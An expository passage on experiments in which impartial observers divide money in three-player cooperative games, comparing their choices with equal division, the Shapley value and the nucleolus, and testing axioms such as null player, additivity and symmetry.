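Bargainers choose what they can get, so their agreements are weak evidence of what they think is fair. Experiments with impartial observers avoid this problem because the observers divide money among other people and gain nothing themselves. De Clippel and Rozen (2022) studied 286 observers at Brown University. In each of seven games, an observer saw what every pair in a group of three could earn and what all three could earn together, then divided the total among the three. Nobody could earn anything alone.

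de Clippel and Rozen used three settings. In the first, three other subjects earned baskets of objects by answering quiz questions, and certain combinations of objects were worth money. In the second, the experimenters handed out the same baskets at random. One of the observers' decisions, picked at random, determined what the three recipients were paid. In the third, the observers divided the fee of three imaginary musicians who could play as a duo or a trio. The amounts were ten times as large, but no real money depended on the choice.

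One of the seven games is Example B with a total of $40 instead of 100. The table converts the average choices into shares of 100.

| Division of Example B | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Nucleolus | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Observers, earned baskets | 44.3 | 28.5 | 27.2 |
| Observers, random baskets | 45.8 | 27.9 | 26.3 |
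| Observers, musicians | 54.2 | 22.3 | 23.5 |

The observers gave A more than an equal share but less than the Shapley value, and far less than the nucleolus. The other games showed the same pattern. Over all the games, the average choices were close to a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, with a weight on the Shapley value of 0.37 for both earned and random baskets and 0.61 for musicians. With a single weight for each setting, the mixture explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the average shares. In the first setting, it described 93 per cent of the individual observers better than the nucleolus or a rule that equalises shares as far as the smaller groups' earnings allow.

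These estimates leave out 12 observers who divided the money unequally in a game where all three recipients had the same role.

The mixture fits because the average choices met three of Shapley's four conditions but not the null player condition. The observers gave away the whole gain, treated recipients with the same role about equally, and made choices that were mostly additive across games. Suppose only A and B together can earn anything, and a rule gives C, the null player, an amount c. Symmetry means that A and B share the rest equally, and additivity and symmetry together make c the same whichever pair can earn the gain. The rule's only free number is therefore the amount it gives a null player. The observers gave the null player $11 to $13 out of $60 in the first two settings and $95 out of $600 in the third.

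The earned and random baskets gave almost the same result, which is relevant to votes that people inherit. If the observers had thought an unearned position deserves less, they should have given the Shapley value less weight when the baskets were random. But they did not know how hard the quiz was or how the answers turned into money, so they may have thought the earned baskets were a matter of luck too.

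d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, ran similar tests online, but in their games players could earn something alone. After they removed careless answers, they had 75 subjects in one experiment and 74 in another. The subjects divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters who had played a video game together.

In one study, subjects dividing a gain among three characters gave more weight to what each could earn alone than the Shapley value does. When the characters could earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, and any two or all three together could earn 60, the Shapley value was 30, 15 and 15, but 14 of the 75 subjects chose shares close to 40, 10 and 10. In another game with the same Shapley value, the characters differed partly in what their pairs could earn, and only three subjects chose shares close to 40, 10 and 10.

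In six games of the second experiment, the Shapley value gave A and B 25 each and C 10, but A could earn more alone than B could. Most subjects gave A the largest share. Their divisions mostly lay between equal shares and all 60 for A, as did the proportional division value in all six games. These subjects seem to have combined equal division with some reward for what a character could earn alone.

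Subjects did not behave as additivity requires, either. Some pairs of games differed only in that each character could earn 5 more alone. An additive rule should give the same division in both games, but only 58 per cent of such comparisons matched, and most of the matches came from people who always divided equally. When a game had a null player, subjects gave that player nothing in only 11 per cent of divisions, and they commonly gave 5, 10 or 15. They did respect symmetry, giving equal shares to characters with the same role in 87 per cent of cases. In 89 to 96 per cent of divisions, no character received less than another who contributed no more.

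The setting may explain some of the equal splits. One subject remarked that players of such games usually share their loot equally. Workers on an online platform also have reason to finish quickly, and an equal split takes little thought.

The first study is closer to a voting game, since in most councils nobody can win alone. But the observers saw no weights in either study, so neither study tests the weight rule directly. d'Eon and Larson's subjects were influenced by the numbers attached to each individual, even when those numbers mattered little to what the group could earn. A party's seats and a shareholder's votes are numbers of the same kind. In the laboratory, inexperienced bargainers also gave more to players with more votes when the votes made no difference to who could win. Impartial people who saw the weights might therefore give them some influence, even if they could not say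 why.
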